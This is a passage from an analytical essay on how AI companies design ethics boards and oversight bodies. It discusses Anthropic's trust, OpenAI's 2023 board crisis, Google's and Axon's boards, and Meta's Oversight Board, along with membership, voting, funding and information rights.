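Morley and colleagues present stockholders' power to act alone as a failsafe, since the trust was new and its trustees might misuse their position. The forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argues instead that if stockholders can overrule or abolish the trust, it may be unable to do anything they strongly dislike. The size of the supermajority they need therefore matters a great deal. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, which quotes an earlier charter, gives one threshold as 85% of the votes, not counting the trust's own. It also says that three-quarters of the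 directors had to approve a charter amendment that modified the trust. These are high barriers, but Anthropic has since amended that charter.

The share offering changed who can overrule the trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees to do so together. This protects the trust from impatient public investors, but much less from the people who run the company. If the trust tried to replace Amodei, his co-founders and staff could together overrule it without anyone else's support.

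Calling the trust "powerless" is still too strong. To overrule it, the founders would have to win over the employees, some of whom joined Anthropic because of its stated mission, and the dispute would probably become public. The trust can also appoint careful directors in ordinary times, when nobody has a reason to fight over the appointments. Mowshowitz's other criticism, that the trust looks like a good governance body but not like an AI safety body, may matter more here. None of the four trustees in October was known mainly for AI safety research, as Christiano was.

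Anthropic was more cautious than Schuett, Reuel and Carlier. In 2023, it called the trust an experiment and said it was not ready to present it as an example for others. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told the Associated Press that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly (ABC News, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026).

OpenAI's nonprofit foundation has broader power than Anthropic's trust, since it can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company. But it also owns 26% of that company and shares many directors with it. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that in this position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Anthropic's trustees choose fewer directors but have no financial stake in the company, which makes them a more credible check on decisions that would cost it money.

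### OpenAI in November 2023

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman and said he had not been "consistently candid" with them. A nonprofit then controlled the company, and its investors could not vote the directors out. Nearly all the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered them jobs. Altman returned after four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

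The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but they lost because the people they needed would not accept the decision. Most of OpenAI's value lay in its staff, who had somewhere else to go. If the directors had held firm, they might have kept full legal control of the company but lost nearly all its staff.

Schuett, Reuel and Carlier conclude from the crisis that who selects a company's directors is vital. But different directors with the same powers would have faced the same threat. They might have done better if they had explained themselves and secured some support among senior staff beforehand. According to Stokel-Walker, an independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, not a concern about AI safety, had led to the dismissal. We therefore cannot tell from the crisis how employees would react if directors removed a chief executive over a specific danger and could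 show them the evidence.

Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic's planned employee stock would give employees tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. If Mowshowitz's reading is right, employees in a revolt like OpenAI's could defeat the trust by a vote, without having to threaten to resign.

### Pressure without legal force

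In both versions of their paper, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier list ways to put pressure on a company that isn't legally required to obey its ethics board. The ethics board can publish its decisions, and its members can resign. Employees can leave or threaten to, and shareholders can campaign for a change. OpenAI's crisis shows that such pressure can be stronger than a legal right, and that it can work against the people who are supposed to oversee the company.

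Publicity is the easiest of these for an ethics board to use, as long as the company has not bound its members to secrecy. It works best when the board can say exactly what is wrong. OpenAI's directors gave the public one vague sentence about candour, so people who might have supported them had little information to judge by. An AI ethics board will often struggle to be specific too, because publishing the details of a dangerous capability may itself be dangerous. It could still announce that it had recommended a delay and that the company had refused.

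Resigning attracts attention, as it did when most of Axon's ethics board left, but a member can do it only once. The company also loses the people most willing to object and may replace them with more agreeable ones. A threat to resign can therefore be more useful than a resignation, as long as the company believes the threat and would mind losing the member.

Losing employees is a greater threat to an AI company, because skilled researchers are scarce and a rival can hire them within days. But an ethics board does not control whether employees leave. Employees who own shares lose money if a delay lowers the company's value, and many will feel more loyal to a chief executive they know than to a board they have never met. A board that wants their support has to earn it before a dispute, for example by involving engineers in its work, as Microsoft's committee does.

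Shareholders are the least likely to help at Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies with the most elaborate structures. Anthropic's public investors hold at most 49.9% of the general vote, so they cannot outvote the founders when the founders agree. At OpenAI, the foundation alone chooses the directors. Shareholders could still sell their stock or criticise the company in public, but most invested to make money, and they are more likely to complain about a delayed model than a risky one.

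## Members, voting rules, money and information

An ethics board that cannot go to court or count on shareholders has to rely on its members and what they know. Google lost its board because employees and some of the members would not accept the people the company had chosen. Most of Axon's board left because the company went ahead with a weapon the board had voted against.

### Google's council of 2019

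On 26 March 2019, Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. Walker (2019) presented it in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* as a complement to the company's internal process for applying its AI principles. Google asked eight outsiders for advice on subjects such as facial recognition and biased algorithms, according to Time. Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center (2019) reported that Google wanted the council to "stress test" a policy it had written internally, and that it chose members for broad diversity and for knowledge the company lacked. The council was to meet four times a year.

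The members of Google's council included Kay Coles James, the president of a conservative think tank, and Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company. Google employees petitioned to remove James, whose views they called "counter to Google's stated values" (IT Pro, *Google scraps embattled AI ethics board after a week*), and almost 2,500 people signed (The Register, 2019). Luciano Floridi, an Oxford professor on the council, supported the petition and said he had not known in advance who the other members would be. Another member, Alessandro Acquisti, resigned, saying the council was not the right forum for him. Google closed the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it.

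Schuett and colleagues conclude that a company can threaten a board's survival by choosing the wrong first members. Floridi's remark suggests that a company could easily reduce this risk by telling candidates who else is joining before they accept. Had Google done this, it could have heard some of the objections in private. Google also dismissed the whole board over a dispute about one or two members.

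### Axon's policing board

Axon makes Tasers and police body cameras. The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, staffed the company's ethics board. Members who later resigned acknowledged in the project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) that the board had some influence at first.

In 2021 Axon told the board about Project ION, a Taser that could be attached to drones or robots. In May 2022 the board voted 8–4 against a pilot, according to the Policing Project's *ION Takeaways*. Later that month a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. A week later, Axon announced that it would develop the weapon for schools and other possible sites of mass shootings, a use the board had never evaluated. Barry Friedman, who chaired the board, told The Markup (2023) that he had "begged" Axon's chief executive not to go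 public without consulting the board, as its operating principles required. Nine members resigned on 6 June.

Schuett, Reuel and Carlier write in both versions of their paper that nine of eleven members left because Axon had not consulted the board. The former members say the board had twelve members, which fits the 8–4 vote. Axon had also consulted them about the weapon for months, and they had clearly said no, but it did not consult them about the new use. A company can therefore get around a duty to consult by changing the project after the vote, unless the rules require it to bring any major change back to the board before announcing it.

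The resignations had some effect. Axon paused development and said it had meant to start a conversation, according to Police Magazine's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022). But the former members reported in January 2023 that the company was still pursuing the idea. Later that year, The Markup reported that Axon had bought a maker of military drones.

In late 2022 Axon replaced the board with an Ethics & Equity Advisory Council, which had 11 members in the United States and 7 in the United Kingdom when Schuett and colleagues wrote the preprint. The council looks at products "through a racial equity and ethics lens", but it comments on only some of Axon's products and can do little about any that Axon does not show it.

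### Choosing and removing members

A company's directors can appoint the first members themselves, as happened at Axon, or set up a formation committee to do it. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier say a committee will often be better, because whoever chooses the members needs time and expertise. They want the ethics board to choose later members itself, since the company could otherwise use appointments to gradually change the board's direction.

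Schuett, Reuel and Carlier cite Meta's Oversight Board as an example of both, but Meta kept a larger role than this suggests. The charter published by the Oversight Board (2023) had Meta pick the first co-chairs and then choose the other members jointly with them. A committee of the board now selects candidates. The bylaws of the Oversight Board (2025) require the full board to vote on these candidates, but still allow the trustees, whom Meta appoints, to reject them. Letting a board choose its own members doesn't guarantee a varied membership. A founding member, writing in Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, wants fewer lawyers and more people from outside North America and Europe.

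Schuett, Reuel and Carlier say that removing a member should require a special majority and a special reason, such as a breach of the code of conduct. A member's decisions on the substance of a case should never be grounds for removal. Under the Oversight Board's very similar rules, two-thirds of the other members can vote to remove someone, but only for breaching the code, and the trustees have to approve.

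However, the bylaws also let the trustees remove a member for a breach without a vote by the board. The main protection for a member with unpopular opinions is therefore that removal requires a breach, and the trustees decide whether one occurred.

A company that cannot dismiss a critic might let the critic's term end instead of renewing it. The Oversight Board handles this well by automatically renewing the terms of members who want to stay and have fulfilled their contracts. Each term lasts three years, and members can serve up to nine years in total.

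### Size, skills, hours and pay

In practice, ethics boards have between 5 and 22 members, according to the journal version. Anthropic's trust has five seats, Google's council had eight members, and Microsoft's committee had 20. The Oversight Board had 22 members at the time of the preprint and 20 by July 2026 (Oversight Board, 2026).

A larger board can take on more cases and include more kinds of people, but it is harder to fill and slower to agree. Members of a small board get to know each other better, but one member's conflict of interest does more damage because each member has a larger share of the votes (a fifth on a board of five, compared with a twentieth on a board of 20). Schuett, Reuel and Carlier suggest that the number of members should grow with the number of cases.

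Schuett, Reuel and Carlier expect most boards to need technical, ethical and legal expertise. They also recommend diversity in gender, race and geography, and add in the preprint that varied perspectives make a board more likely to notice unprecedented risks. Senior members find it easier to get information and be heard by directors, which matters most when a board can only advise. But senior people are hard to recruit, and junior people often do the actual work.

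Schuett, Reuel and Carlier also advise companies to consider how the public sees a candidate. Famous members add glamour that the company may use for publicity, while very controversial ones may put off other candidates. This advice can conflict with the advice on diversity if a company also wants a range of political views, as Google apparently did. For a board meant to prevent large-scale harm, I would prioritize expertise over political balance.

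None of the external boards Schuett, Reuel and Carlier looked at seems to require full-time work. Axon's board had two official meetings a year, with informal contact in between. Members received $5,000 a year, another $5,000 for each meeting they attended, and travel expenses, so someone who attended both meetings earned $15,000. Oversight Board members work part-time, which the authors take to mean 15 to 20 hours a week, and reportedly earn six-figure salaries.

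Two meetings a year may be enough to discuss general policy, but not to check the risk assessment of every new model. Those checks take many hours, and Schuett, Reuel and Carlier expect qualified people with the time to be scarce and expensive. Good pay also creates a problem, because a member with a six-figure salary has more to lose by resigning. The Oversight Board's charter reduces the financial pressure on members by forbidding the trust to base their pay on their decisions.

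### What counts as a majority

Suppose seven members of a ten-member ethics board attend a meeting and vote five to two for a motion to oppose a release. The motion passes if the rules require a majority of those present, which is four votes. It fails if they require a majority of all members, which is six. If the quorum is eight, the seven members cannot hold a valid vote.

The Oversight Board's quorum is a majority of its members, and a majority of those present decides. With 20 members, 11 have to attend, and six of them, or 30% of the board, can decide a vote. For ordinary cases, a panel of five decides and none of them may abstain, but a majority of the full board can send the draft decision to a new panel. This lets a large board work in small groups while keeping a check on decisions made by a panel majority of only three people.

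Schuett and colleagues warn that if the quorum or the required majority is too high, the board may be biased towards inaction. They do not say whether inaction makes the company more or less cautious. This presumably depends on whether the company needs the board's approval to release a model or may release it unless the board vetoes it. A deadlock would block the release only in the first case.

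The default also determines which members gain by staying away. With a quorum of eight, any three of the ten members can prevent a vote by not attending. Under an approval rule, three cautious members could hold up a release this way, while under a veto rule, three members loyal to the company could protect it from a veto. A company that is serious about preventing disasters should therefore require approval, or at least set a low quorum for vetoes. The drawback is that a poorly attended board could hold up harmless models too, and the company might lose patience with it.

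Schuett, Reuel and Carlier warn that a board may respond badly to emergencies if it cannot call special meetings, or can meet only when the company asks. The Oversight Board's lead co-chair or a majority of its members can call a special meeting, with two days' notice if it is remote and less in an imminent emergency. The Oversight Board has up to 90 days to select an ordinary case and aims to decide it within another 90. Even its expedited reviews can take 30 days, which would be too slow for a model due for release in a week.

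### Money

An ethics board may need money for pay, staff, meetings and outside experts. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier put the amount at anywhere from almost nothing to tens of millions of dollars a year, and give the annual budget of Meta's Oversight Board as $20 million. If the company pays the board directly, it can use the money as leverage, so they prefer indirect funding. For example, Meta pays several years' funding in advance into the trust behind the Oversight Board.

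The bylaws commit Meta to at least six years of upfront funding that it cannot take back, so it cannot punish the board for a ruling by cutting the current year's budget. But Meta decides on later funding after reading the trust's annual reports, so it regains leverage as the money runs out. According to Carozza, a co-chair of the board, in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment to Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, Meta has since added enough to keep the board going through 2028.

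The founding member who wrote in Just Security says that dependence on Meta, the trust's only funder, has not compromised the board's independence, but still calls it a vulnerability. The proposed remedy is an industry-wide fund. This would weaken any one company's leverage, though companies that all disliked the same ruling could still cut the fund together. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier mention philanthropists as another source and consider state funding implausible.

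### Information and outside experts

Money does not help much if the members are misinformed. Managers may, deliberately or not, be too positive, withhold or exaggerate facts, send them late or bury them in long documents. Employees whom the members trust can give a less filtered account, but these relationships take time to build, and most employees cannot supply the minutes of directors' meetings. Whistleblowers may be too negative. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier expect the most objective information to come from internal audit and outside assurance providers, and advise boards to cross-check several sources.

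A right to information is weaker if the company decides when it applies. The Oversight Board can ask Meta for anything it reasonably requires to make a decision. But the bylaws allow Meta to decline if it determines that the board does not reasonably need the information, or if there are technical, legal, privacy or safety obstacles. An AI company could use a similar clause to withhold the test results that matter most. An ethics board should at least be able to take a refusal to the directors or make the refusal public.

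A board can also hire a law or consulting firm, commission an audit, or work with academics who try to break a model's safeguards. This helps when members lack time or expertise, or doubt what the company has told them. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier see little value in the board hiring outside experts when the company would use the same ones anyway. A company open to an outside audit can commission one directly, and the board would then be paying for a second check of the same work.

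Schuett, Reuel and Carlier underrate one benefit of letting an ethics board commission audits. Whoever commissions an audit usually decides what it covers and who sees the results, so the board could ask about a danger that management would prefer to leave out.

Outside auditors are not automatically independent either. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks AI companies to let several outside organisations work inside them. Under its conditions, the companies should not own or govern these evaluators, do other significant business with them or make their pay depend on what they find. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, objects that many of the forum's twelve member organisations share people and funders and have close ties to the industry. The head of one, for example,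 used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Organisations with similar backgrounds may overlook the same things, though these ties do not show that any evaluation was wrong. An ethics board that wants an independent second opinion should check who funds its auditors.

### What Oversight Board members want from AI companies

In July 2026 two members of the Oversight Board recommended much of its design to AI companies in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026). They call for independent bodies with irrevocable funding, whose members serve fixed, staggered terms and can be removed only for cause. Under their proposal, these bodies would publish binding and advisory decisions, with reasons, and the company would have to respond publicly to both kinds.

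Schuett, Reuel and Carlier had already recommended advance funding and limits on removing members. They treat publication mainly as one option among several, whereas Yoshino and Lemos make it a minimum requirement. I think Yoshino and Lemos are right about replies in particular, because a mandatory reply takes a company little effort and makes it harder to ignore advice quietly. Meta has 60 days to respond to a recommendation, but an AI company could release a model long before 60 days pass, so it should have to reply before the release.

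Yoshino and Lemos also want the body to apply standards that the company cannot change for its own convenience, such as international human rights law. Human rights law suits disputes about speech better than decisions about dangerous models, since it gives little guidance on how much pandemic risk is acceptable.

The Oversight Board is arguing from its own example, which it admits is "far from perfect". By its own count, Meta has adopted about 75% of its more than 300 recommendations in whole or in part, but this figure doesn't show how many were hard for Meta to adopt. The board continued its campaign in October with an open letter, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026). It would gain influence if AI companies copied its model, and perhaps new funders if they hired it.

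### Who oversees the ethics board?

An ethics board with real power could misuse it or neglect its work. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier do not solve this problem, but they suggest that a central organisation could oversee the ethics boards of several companies. They call this organisation a "meta oversight board", a name unrelated to the company Meta.

The Oversight Board's trustees already partly supervise it. They approve its budget and make sure it keeps to its purpose, but may not interfere in cases. However, they oversee only one board, and they are appointed by the company that board is supposed to check. A central body could compare boards and notice if one never objected to anything. It would be hard to set up while so few AI companies have powerful ethics boards, and the same questions would arise about who appoints and pays its members. As reported, the standards authority that Google,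 OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would not fill this role, because it would set standards for the companies rather than supervise their ethics boards.
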